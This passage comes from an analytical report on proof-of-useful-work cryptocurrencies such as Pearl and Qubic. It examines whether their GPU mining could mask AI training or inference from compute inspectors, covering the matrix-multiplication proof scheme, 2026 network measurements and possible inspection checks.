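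Thin noise opens another loophole, because a miner who starts with matrices of zeros can compute the final product with little work. The proof therefore uses the intermediate results. A computer multiplies large matrices in small square tiles and builds up each tile as a running sum. In the example there are 128³, or about 2.1 million, intermediate tiles, and the noise makes each one unpredictable. The miner hashes them and wins if a hash falls below the network's target, so each tile is one chance to win, much like a guess in Bitcoin. Pearl instead combines the intermediate results for a tile into one value and hashes that value.

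Someone checking the proof recalculates the winning tile. The scheme's security depends on a conjecture that nobody can compute all the intermediate tiles much faster than by doing the multiplication.

### Overhead, and where the matrices come from

In a later paper with the same title, Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) timed the scheme on matrices with the dimensions used in the large language models Llama 70B and DeepSeek-V3. It took 7.8 to 34.3% longer than Nvidia's standard library for 8-bit whole numbers, with the smallest overhead on the largest matrices. Compared with vLLM, a common program for running models, it was between 32% faster and 22% slower. Together AI, a cloud company that has endorsed Pearl, said that GPUs doing AI work could produce the coin "at no additional cost". The measurements don't support that, though a block reward could be worth more than the extra computing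 time.

The matrices can come from inference or training, or they can be arbitrary. Inference is easiest to use, because many models run in 8-bit integers and the model's parameters stay the same, so the miner can hash them once in advance. Training is harder. Kimpson and colleagues consider it highly likely that anyone training a frontier model would use 16-bit floating-point numbers, and Komargodski and Weinstein still listed floating-point arithmetic as an open problem in 2026. Pearl's developers issued a specification for a floating-point version in September, so this obstacle may not last.

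Miners can also multiply random matrices. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, made 20 proofs from random matrices, and all 20 passed Pearl's verification program. A mining pool then accepted 44 shares that Basu produced the same way. The designers meant the scheme to check that the miner multiplied the matrices and to let the miner choose which matrices to use.

### Pearl's network in 2026

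Pearl began operating on 27 April 2026, according to Philpot (2026), and miners rushed to join within weeks. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, could earn about $33.80 a day, but that returns were already falling fast as more miners joined.

Basu measured the network at the end of May and in June. The coin's price rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and then fell to $0.61 within nine days in May, so a checker should update the figures before using them.

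| Measure | Pearl, around June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hashrate (not comparable with Bitcoin's) | 24 EH/s |
| Equivalent number of RTX 3090 cards | About 320,000 |
| Estimated power | 112 MW |
| Paid to miners | $1.63 million a day at $0.76 a coin |
| Cost of renting the equivalent cards | $1.54 million a day |

The power estimate assumes 350 W per card. It could be too low because it leaves out the rest of each computer, or too high because newer cards do more work per watt.

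Basu also classified by speed 8,012 machines at AlphaPool, a pool with about 21% of the hashrate. Around 78% performed like mid-range consumer cards or those just below the top models, and only 3.6% performed like an H100 or better. Pearl doesn't require Nvidia hardware, since an AMD chip produced 41 of Basu's accepted shares.

The most widely used mining program seems to do no AI work. Basu found no text in it relating to AI software, and while running, it used only 2.7 to 3.7 GB of the card's memory, too little for most language models. The likely reason is that combining mining with inference would cut a card's hashrate by an estimated 10 to 30%, and many miners were barely breaking even.

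Basu concludes that the whole network produces no useful AI computation, which goes further than the evidence. The analysis covers only one program and one pool, and anyone mining with real AI matrices elsewhere would submit proofs that look the same. Still, the conclusion fairly describes the typical Pearl miner. Some miners don't know this. One told viewers of a video that five RTX 5090s, previously rented out for inference, were now doing "useful work for AI and LLMs" by mining Pearl.

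### Qubic and Monero

Qubic has been running since April 2022. According to ForkLog, its founder, Sergey Ivancheglo, built it to support an AI project called Aigarth. Qubic's developers say its miners' computation trains AI, but Qubic became widely known in 2025 for mining a different currency.

That currency was Monero, whose hash function is designed for ordinary processors. Qubic had its miners' machines mine Monero, sold the coins, and used the proceeds to buy and destroy its own tokens, according to a company release carried by The Defiant. This supported the price of the tokens that miners received, and Monero miners switched to Qubic because it paid better.

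Qubic's share of Monero's hashrate rose from 2% in May to as much as 40% in July, then fell to between 10 and 15% after a boycott, according to DL News' *Monero miners lampoon Qubic’s thwarted 51% attack as publicity stunt* (2025). On 12 August Qubic (2025) announced that it had passed 51%, enough in principle to rewrite recent payments. DL News reported that its share soon dropped to just over 35%, but that the exchange Kraken had meanwhile paused Monero deposits as a precaution.

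Qubic showed that it could attract and direct a large part of another network's hashrate. It is less certain that Qubic ever held more than half, because that figure comes from Qubic itself, and The Block's *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025) had reported that Qubic planned to stop publishing its hashrate after 2 August.

None of this is evidence of AI training. Monero's hashing, like Bitcoin's, is unrelated to AI, and Qubic's release listed distributed AI training among the uses it was still expanding into. Better evidence would be a trained model that outsiders could test, with records that let them repeat part of the training.

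The claim that a site is "mining Qubic" is therefore too vague for an inspector to test. Monero shares can account for a processor's time, just as Bitcoin shares account for an ASIC's. If the operator says the machines spend the rest of their time on Qubic's AI work, the inspector should treat that part as a claim to be doing AI.

### When the mining claim is true

The operator of a hall full of H100s could truthfully say that it mines Pearl and supply a complete log of valid shares. The shares would show that someone performed at least a certain number of multiplications, but the matrices could have been random, or could have come from a customer's chatbot or, with a suitable version of the scheme, a training run.

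*The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026) models a network in which owners divide their computers between pure mining, pure useful work and both at once. A valid proof rules out pure useful work, but it could come from a computer that is only mining or from one doing both.

Several checks that work for Bitcoin are less useful for Pearl. An inspector should expect to find GPUs at a Pearl mine. Counting them doesn't help much either, because data centre chips can also mine Pearl. In Basu's figures, an H100 rented at the lowest price earned about 9% more than it cost. A site's unexplained power could be close to zero even if every megawatt was also being used to train a model.

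The overhead is also modest. If it applied to the whole job, a 29-day run on 10,000 H100s would take 31 to 39 days, and the operator would earn coins while it ran.

The public ledger does not necessarily reveal the matrices either. Komargodski and Weinstein point out that a miner can keep them private with a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the work is valid without revealing the data. That would suit a company with confidential models, but an inspector would have to rely on the pool or the operator for the data.

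### Why a large run would still be conspicuous

Pearl's network was too small in June to hide a large site. An H100 produces 500 to 700 TH/s according to Basu's classification, so 10,000 of them would have produced 5 to 7 EH/s, equal to 21 to 29% of the network's total hashrate. A 100 MW site with 70,000 H100s would have produced more than all the other miners combined. The total hashrate is public, and an increase that large would have led people to look for its source.

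The payouts also limit how large a site could support itself by mining alone. That limit should be estimated from the cost of the chips, which is far higher than the cost of their power. At $1.50 an hour, the lowest rent in Basu's figures, $1.63 million a day would pay for only about 45,000 H100s worldwide, which would draw 63 MW at 1.4 kW each. The same money would pay for about 1,360 MW of electricity at $50 per MWh. An operator who claimed to run 100 MW of H100s purely to mine Pearl would have been giving up a better income from renting them out.

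This limit moves with the coin's price, and at the price's peak in May it would have been about 140 MW. It applies only to an operator who depends on mining income. An operator with another use for the results can run a far larger site, so an inspector who finds a Pearl mine larger than its payouts can support has good reason to ask what the multiplications are for.

Unlike Pearl mining, large-scale training also needs fast links between chips. *SEDULity* (2025), which proposes a rival currency secured by training, points out that even sending miners someone else's matrices would be slow. Two 8-bit matrices of 40,000 by 40,000 numbers come to 3.2 GB. They take 26 seconds to download at one gigabit per second, but a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second can multiply them in about 0.13 seconds. Thousands of gaming cards in different homes are therefore very unlikely to be training a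 large model together through Pearl mining.

A single site that holds its own data doesn't have that problem, but it would need the dense cabling of an AI cluster, and an inspector could ask why a mine had it. The cabling is weaker evidence about inference, which may need only a few connected chips. Power readings might also show the rhythm of training, but none of the experiments with such readings included Pearl mining, so someone would first have to record the power use of a Pearl mine.

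### Letting the inspector choose the matrices

An inspector could try to recognise AI work from the matrices. Basu found that uniformly random values look quite different from a model's parameters, which cluster near zero, but also that a miner could defeat a simple statistical test with almost no extra work. This method would therefore be a poor basis for a treaty.

For a stronger check, the inspector could supply a random number and have the miner generate its matrices from it. The inspector could then generate the same matrices, hash them and compare the result with the hash in the miner's proof. Matrices made this way can't contain a model's parameters or training data, so the multiplication would be as useless as Bitcoin's hashing, and the inspector could again account for the power it used. If the miner used zero-knowledge proofs, the inspector would also need the ordinary proofs behind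 them. The inspector would still have to check for other work on the same chips.

A typical Pearl miner would lose very little by complying with the request, because the main mining program already appears to generate its matrices from a random seed. An operator whose matrices came from real AI work would have to refuse or give up that work. It might refuse for a lawful reason, such as running an inference business, but it would then have to declare the AI work and let the inspector check it.
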